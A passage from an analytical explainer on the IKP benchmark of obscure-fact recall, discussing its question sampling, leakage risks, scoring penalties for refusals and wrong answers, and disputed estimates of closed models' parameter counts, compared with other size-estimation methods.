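The mix affects comparisons between models. If one model scored 20 points higher than another on questions about computer scientists and the same on everything else, it would lead by nearly nine points across the three tiers.

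Scores also depend on the choice of subfield. On average, models recognised 44% of IKP's programming-language researchers but only 18% of its computer architects, although the architects averaged more citations (3,151 against 2,596). Replacing one group with the other would change the scores even though every question would still be about an obscure computer scientist.

Facts that nobody has entered in a database can't become IKP questions. For example, the organisers of Hackergame, the student hacking contest, published its challenge titles in an online repository, but Wikidata has no obvious field for them. It also has no obvious field for most of what people know about their own town or trade.

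Li's method narrows the selection further. Sampling by page views favours subjects that have a Wikipedia article, and some of the rarest facts drop out because they have no second source to check against. The hardest tier, T7, therefore contains obscure facts that at least two people recorded. Models may know less about obscure facts in general than their T7 scores suggest.

Making the answers more reliable can also make the questions less varied. When Li limited a round to the most trustworthy types of fact, all 18 T7 candidates he checked passed. A set of questions only about river mouths and founding years would have few wrong keys, but it would measure a very small part of what models know.

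Questions taken from ordinary prose, as in AutoBencher, HalluLens and ElephantBench, can cover a wider range of facts but need more checking.

### Leaks and fresh questions

If published questions and answers end up in a model's training text, its score no longer shows how much it learned from other sources.

Pine AI's repository makes such a leak fairly likely for IKP. It contains the questions as well as result files for 188 models, so the same correct answers may appear many times. Its licence allows anyone to copy the questions if they give credit. A founding year that once appeared in two or three documents could then appear in hundreds. Developers can remove duplicates and known test files from their training text, but outsiders usually can't check whether they have.

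Leaks would distort scores on the hardest tiers most. A model that already scores 99% on T3 has almost nothing to gain, but one that scores 20% on T7 could rise to nearly 100%. A model that had learned the leaked answers would also be marked correct on questions whose answer keys are wrong. A sudden run of correct marks on questions known to be faulty would therefore be a warning sign of a leak, but only if the test-maker's own software introduced the mistakes, because a model could learn Wikidata's mistakes from Wikidata itself.

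As a remedy, Li suggests drawing new questions about different subjects, and the repository describes a second version of IKP with a held-out set of questions. A new set also helps detect leaks. Models released before April 2026 can't have trained on the published questions, so a test-maker can use them to match the difficulty of the old and new sets. If those models average 20% on both sets, but a later model scores 45% on the old set and 30% on the new one, about 15 points of its score on the old set probably come from the leak.

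New questions will also contain mistakes, however, because they come from the same records, and the wrong keys will again collect in the top tier. Li needed only 51 replacement questions, but his ten rounds of replacements took about 10,000 calls to the landmarks and the judge, plus about 120 checks by hand. Google could also withdraw Gemini 3.1 Pro, the landmark that separates T6 from T7, though anyone can keep a copy of the five open landmarks.

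Drawing new questions also doesn't help if a developer trains a model directly on the records. Software could turn millions of Wikidata entries into sentences, and a model trained on them would do better on both new and old questions. Li cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, so a developer would probably have to choose part of it. The model's answers would count as knowledge, since it would have stored those facts. But the tiers would no longer show how it handles rare facts, because facts that are rare elsewhere would be common in its training text.

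## What do scores on tiered questions say about a model?

GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% on IKP. From that score, Li estimates that the model has about 4.7 trillion parameters; OpenAI does not disclose the actual number. The estimate combines a theory about how much room facts take up in a model with a line fitted to the scores of models whose sizes are public.

### From facts to parameters

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, nine such questions are enough to find the right year, because each one halves the number of years left. A founding year therefore takes about nine bits to store.

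In 2025, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented facts to estimate that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 for GPT-style models. A model that knew 10 billion founding years would need 45 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 25 billion at 3.6. These are minimums because the model also needs room for grammar and skills, and it may not use all the room it has.

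IKP tests very few of the facts a model knows. At nine bits each, the answers to the 1,311 questions Li kept total about 11,800 bits, which would fit in roughly 6,000 parameters. So even a perfect score would by itself be almost no evidence of a model's size. Estimating size from the score works only if a model that knows these obscure facts also knows a vast number of others like them. That assumption is reasonable for a model trained on general text, but not for one trained on the IKP questions.

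### Reading a size off a score

To get from a score to a size, Li compared closed models with open ones. He took 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line to their scores:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. The R-squared is 0.910, meaning the line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Solving for size gives:

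parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

For GPT-5.5, 0.826 minus 0.242 is 0.584. Dividing by 0.159 gives 3.673, and 10 to that power is about 4,700 billion.

Small differences in score have large effects. One extra point raises the estimate by 16%, and 4.8 extra points double it.

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn, refitting the line and predicting the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. Predictions were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%. His 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 either way, so GPT-5.5 could have from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

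Some predictions were much further off. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. The storage argument gives a minimum size, but the line gives the typical size of a model with a given score, so its estimate can be too high.

The interval may also be too narrow for closed models. Li left out open models that refused extremely often or that later training had degraded, and closed models may have the same problems. Above 1 trillion parameters, the line is based on very few models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 is an extrapolation.

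Scores from larger models could help test the line. An article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (2026), gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 3.5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The article isn't very reliable, since it attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI. If its figures are right, the line predicts IKP scores of about 79% for Kimi K3 and 81% for Qwen 3.8.

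Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Among 41 such open models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Li concludes that facts are spread across all the experts, so he estimates total size. Sturb and LawrenceC agree that total size predicts scores better, but think these percentages exaggerate the difference because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. In the April data, using active instead of total parameters made the median prediction error only 13% larger.

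### How much of the straight line comes from the design

Li attributes the straight line to the long tail. Larger models remember facts further down the list, and he says the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically as the cutoff falls. But this isn't true of a Zipfian text, where lowering the cutoff tenfold gives ten times as many facts. In the imaginary text of 10,000 facts, 100 appear at least 100 times and 1,000 appear at least 10 times.

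The share of mentions grows logarithmically. Each tenfold step down the list, from the top 10 facts to all 10,000, adds about 23 percentage points. If models stored facts in order of frequency and in proportion to their size, a test that picked mentions at random would produce a nearly straight line. IKP doesn't pick questions that way, because its landmark models set the tier boundaries.

A simple calculation, not in Li's paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose each landmark correctly answers every question in its own tier and the tiers below, but none in the tiers above. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores, so the first landmark scores 1/7, the second 2/7, and so on.

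| Landmark | Parameters | Score if sorting worked perfectly | Score on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 57% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | 71% | 72% |

From the first landmark to the fifth, the score rises by 4/7, or 57.1 points, while size increases 2,000-fold. That is 17.3 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. The calculation uses only the number of tiers and the landmarks' sizes. The scores in the third column lie close to a straight line because the landmarks are fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

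The slope depends on which landmarks are used. Without Qwen 3 32B, T3 and T4 would merge, leaving six tiers, and the same calculation would give 15.1 points. The slope therefore reflects how IKP is built more than how models store facts.

The design also largely determines the size estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the landmark for T6. A model that answered everything in T1 to T6 and nothing in T7 would score 85.7%, which the formula converts to 7.4 trillion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 85.6%, which converts to 7.3 trillion. The formula would have given about the same estimate for a T6 landmark of any other size.

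The other 88 open models, which come from many companies, also fall near the line. The design doesn't explain this, because the sorting rule doesn't force a model from Meta or Google to score between a smaller and a larger Qwen model. This is good evidence that, across companies, larger models generally recall more rare facts.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the T5 questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. Their overall scores were 51.1% and 72.6%. The formula converts these scores to about 49 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, which would make the newer model 22 times smaller.

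A low score can mean that a model lacks the facts or that it declines to state them. Li attributes most of the gap between the older and newer models to refusals. It is much more likely that Anthropic trained the newer model to be more cautious than that it knows less, but Li acknowledges that the older model's answers don't prove the newer one still knows the same facts.

The Claude Opus models show a similar pattern. Without reasoning, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li notes that the later models refuse far more often, so he treats their estimates as lower bounds and doesn't think the models are shrinking.

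Reasoning can also change a model's estimated size. It raises DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which increases the estimate about 12-fold even though the model has 1.6 trillion parameters either way. It lowers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 11 points, which cuts that model's estimate to a fifth. Across 30 pairs of results with and without reasoning, the average gain was only 2.3 points. For closed models, Li's main table uses the higher score, whether it came with or without reasoning.

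A test-maker can reward caution by taking away marks for wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 40 questions correctly in a tier of 200, but only one of them refuses when unsure:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score with no penalty | Score if a wrong answer costs one mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 40 | 160 | 0 | 20% | −60% |
| Cautious model | 40 | 10 | 150 | 20% | 15% |

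The penalty separates the two models but doesn't show how many of the 150 refused questions the cautious model could have answered. The guesser's −60% would also cancel marks it earned in easier tiers. A test-maker can prevent that with a floor, which raises any negative tier score to zero.

Li tried several penalties on the July data, refitting the line each time. All the estimates below use the floor.

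| Marks lost per wrong answer | R-squared | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 5.3T | 3.5T | 2.2T | 0.5T |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 5.2T | 4.9T | 1.5T | 0.9T |
| 1 | 0.934 | 5.7T | 4.8T | 1.2T | 1.2T |
| 2 | 0.920 | 5.4T | 5.8T | 1.3T | 1.5T |

GPT-4.1 hardly ever refuses to answer. When it fails to answer a T5 to T7 question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 98–99% of the time. With no penalty for wrong answers, it appears to be four times the size of Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one mark, the two appear equal in size, and with two marks Opus appears larger. The R-squared barely changes, so the fit to open models gives little reason to prefer one of these size estimates.

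### The dispute over GPT-5.5's size

The April version of IKP took away one mark for each wrong answer, used a floor contrary to its text, and estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC removed the floor and the 131 questions they had flagged, and got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion.

The floor matters so much because small models tend to guess more. It raises their scores a lot and hardly affects the best models, so the fitted line becomes flatter. On a flatter line, the same lead in score corresponds to a much larger difference in size. An invented example shows the effect:

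| | With the floor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Open model, 10 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |
| Open model, 1 trillion parameters | 60% | 56% |
| Closed model, size unknown | 75% | 73% |
| Points per tenfold increase in size | 15 | 28 |
| Estimated size of the closed model | 10 trillion | about 4 trillion |

The closed model loses only two points, but its estimated size falls by more than half. The real slopes were similar. A tenfold increase in size added 14.7 points in the April version and about 28 after Sturb and LawrenceC's changes.

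Their version, which has no floor, fitted the open models less well. The R-squared fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. Any scoring rule is somewhat arbitrary, so the best argument for keeping the floor is that the rule with it predicted known model sizes better overall.

But their version's estimates were closer for some of the largest open models, which matter most for judging GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion parameters, and the April version estimated 3.1 trillion while theirs estimated 680 billion. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion, and the April version estimated 424 billion while theirs estimated 760 billion.

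Sturb and LawrenceC said nobody should treat 1.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.5's real size. They presented the figure as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on choices about method.

Li's reply supported this. He recalculated the estimates with different penalties, with and without the floor, and with all open models or only mixtures of experts. The estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 to about 41 trillion for Gemini 3.1 Pro. He said he chose his settings to get the highest R-squared on open models. That is a weak basis for the choice, because a penalty of half a mark with the floor fitted slightly better than the published setting (0.920 against 0.917), and Sturb and LawrenceC got 0.925 with a penalty of a quarter of a mark.

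He also wrote that he should have reported a range, because the spread was too wide to give any single number honestly, and that IKP could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The July revision has no penalty, so tier scores can't be negative and the floor has no effect. Li argues that a measuring instrument shouldn't have settings that people can adjust to get the answer they want.

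| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Penalty | Floor | Parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, April | 1 mark | yes | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29.0 trillion |
| Sturb and LawrenceC | 1 mark | no | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion |
| Li, July | none | no effect | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

Dropping the penalty makes the method simpler and easier to check, but it favours models that guess. With a one-mark penalty and no floor, the July data give 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5, the same as Sturb and LawrenceC's estimate.

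The estimates also changed when the scoring rule stayed the same. In his reply, Li used the April data with no penalty and estimated that GPT-5.5 had 7.6 trillion parameters. The same rule gave 4.7 trillion in July. The 89 doubtful questions had little effect on the estimates, so most of the difference must have another cause, perhaps the additional open models or new answers.

Despite their criticism, Sturb and LawrenceC thought the basic idea of estimating a model's size from the facts it has memorised was sound. They called the questions and method a real contribution, and they upheld Li's finding that newer open models recall rare facts no better than older ones of the same size.

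### Recall at a fixed size

In 2024 Xiao and colleagues proposed that the capability a model can achieve per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, a trend they called the "Densing Law". If so, a new model with half as many parameters could match one released three and a half months earlier.

Li tested whether this applies to rare facts, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. He fitted their scores to both size and release date. If the law held for IKP, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.29 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

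This rules out the improvement the law predicts, but models may have become slightly better at storing facts. Over the whole period, the law predicts that models would need less than 1/600 as many parameters for the same score. The top of the interval corresponds to about a fifth as many, and the central estimate to about half as many.

Li also compared IKP scores with the scores companies had published for GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, and for MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects.

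| Test | Open models | Variation explained by size | Change per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | +0.03 points |
| IKP | 93 | 91% | +0.09 points |

Models of the same size gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond, so a high score there may just mean that a model is recent. Scores on the two tests of factual recall barely changed for models of the same size. The SimpleQA result comes from only ten models, but it is useful because SimpleQA's questions are unrelated to IKP's landmarks.

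If newer models refuse more often, they will lose marks under the July scoring even if they know more, so greater caution could hide an improvement in recall. But Sturb and LawrenceC also found no meaningful trend in the April data, where a refusal scored higher than a wrong answer. The result held with and without the floor, without the open landmarks, and with separate adjustments for each company and each model family.

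Li described the result as a falsification of the Densing Law. They disagreed mainly with that description, pointing out that the law was never meant to cover factual recall.

If newer models stored facts much more efficiently than older ones, a line fitted to the older models would overestimate the newer models' size. Open models show little sign of such a gain, but a company with closed models could have found a better method and kept it secret.

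### Estimating size from famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses texts that almost every model has seen many times, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Larger models remember the exact wording better. The method works as follows:

1. Take short passages of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous texts and ask the model for the next word.
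2. Do the same with four obscure texts, to measure how well the model predicts words it hasn't memorised.
3. Record the model's accuracy for each famous text and passage length, both as it stands and minus its accuracy on the obscure texts. This gives 444 numbers.
4. Combine them into a single score, using the weighted sum that varies most between models.
5. Convert the score into a size using a curve fitted to 19 open models, then halve the result to be conservative.
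6. Separately, test whether the model is consistently more accurate than each open model of known size. If it is, treat the largest model it beats as another minimum.

The final estimate is the larger of the two minimums. It takes 123,000 prompts per model, because Nikolić tests 100 passages of each length from every text and asks about each passage in five ways. The method needs no judge model or human-checked answer key. Refusals are also less of a problem, since one of the prompts tells the model to guess if unsure.

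The 19 open models in step 5 have between 8 and 405 billion parameters and use all of them for every word. When Nikolić left out one model at a time, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true value.

The method then gave valid minimums for all 16 open mixtures of experts, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the real size. The curve overestimated WizardLM-2 8x22B, giving 302 billion parameters when the model has 176 billion. Nikolić argues that this shouldn't happen, because a mixture of experts can't memorise more than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. The minimum for WizardLM-2 was valid only because the method halves the curve's estimate as a safety margin, which brought it down to 151 billion.

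The method also assumes that models have seen the famous texts about equally often. In support of this, Nikolić found that models largely agree on which of these texts are easiest to predict, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. But models might also agree because some texts are more repetitive. The lower figure is weak evidence because a ranking of only four texts can easily change by chance.

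The table compares the results for closed models with Li's July estimates.

| Model | Minimum from famous texts | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion | 0.2–2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
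| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |

These results don't contradict each other, because a model can be much larger than its minimum. Claude Sonnet 4's results do conflict, because its minimum is 405 billion parameters but its IKP score converts to only 49 billion, with a 90% interval that ends at about 157 billion. If the minimum is right, refusals made the model look at least eight times smaller than it is.

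The two methods' size estimates also move in opposite directions from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5. The estimate from IKP scores falls from about 78 billion parameters to 28 billion, while the minimum from famous texts rises from 35 billion to 49 billion. Again, greater caution in the newer model could explain the fall on IKP.

A model's score on reproducing famous texts can give a minimum for its size, but not a maximum. Because several OpenAI models have minimums of about 111 billion parameters, Nikolić suggests that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger. But Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has the same minimum, and it has 1 trillion parameters. OpenAI might also have trained its models not to reproduce texts word for word, which would lower their scores.

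### What training figures reveal about size

In December 2026, Anthropic published its pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. Refusals can't affect it, so it is a cleaner measure than an IKP score. But the curve doesn't reveal a model's size, because more parameters, more text and better training methods can all lower the loss.

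According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate this number.

That limits the combination of size and training text, but not size alone. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. With 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 83 trillion tokens, or one with 800 billion on about 21 trillion. If either model were a mixture of experts, its total number of parameters could be several times higher.

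The disclosure led Vladimir Nesov to lower a guess for the Opus 4 models from 650 to about 450 billion active parameters, in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov reasoned partly from what Anthropic charges and what running the models probably costs. Li says estimates from prices and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know what hardware a company uses or how efficiently it runs.

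Nesov's calculation seems to assume a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, which would mean about 3.6 trillion in total. That is within Li's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, but well above the upper limits for Opus 4.7 (2.4 trillion) and Opus 4.8 (753 billion). Nesov's figure is only a guess, but we would expect a gap in that direction if refusals make the later Opus models look too small on IKP.
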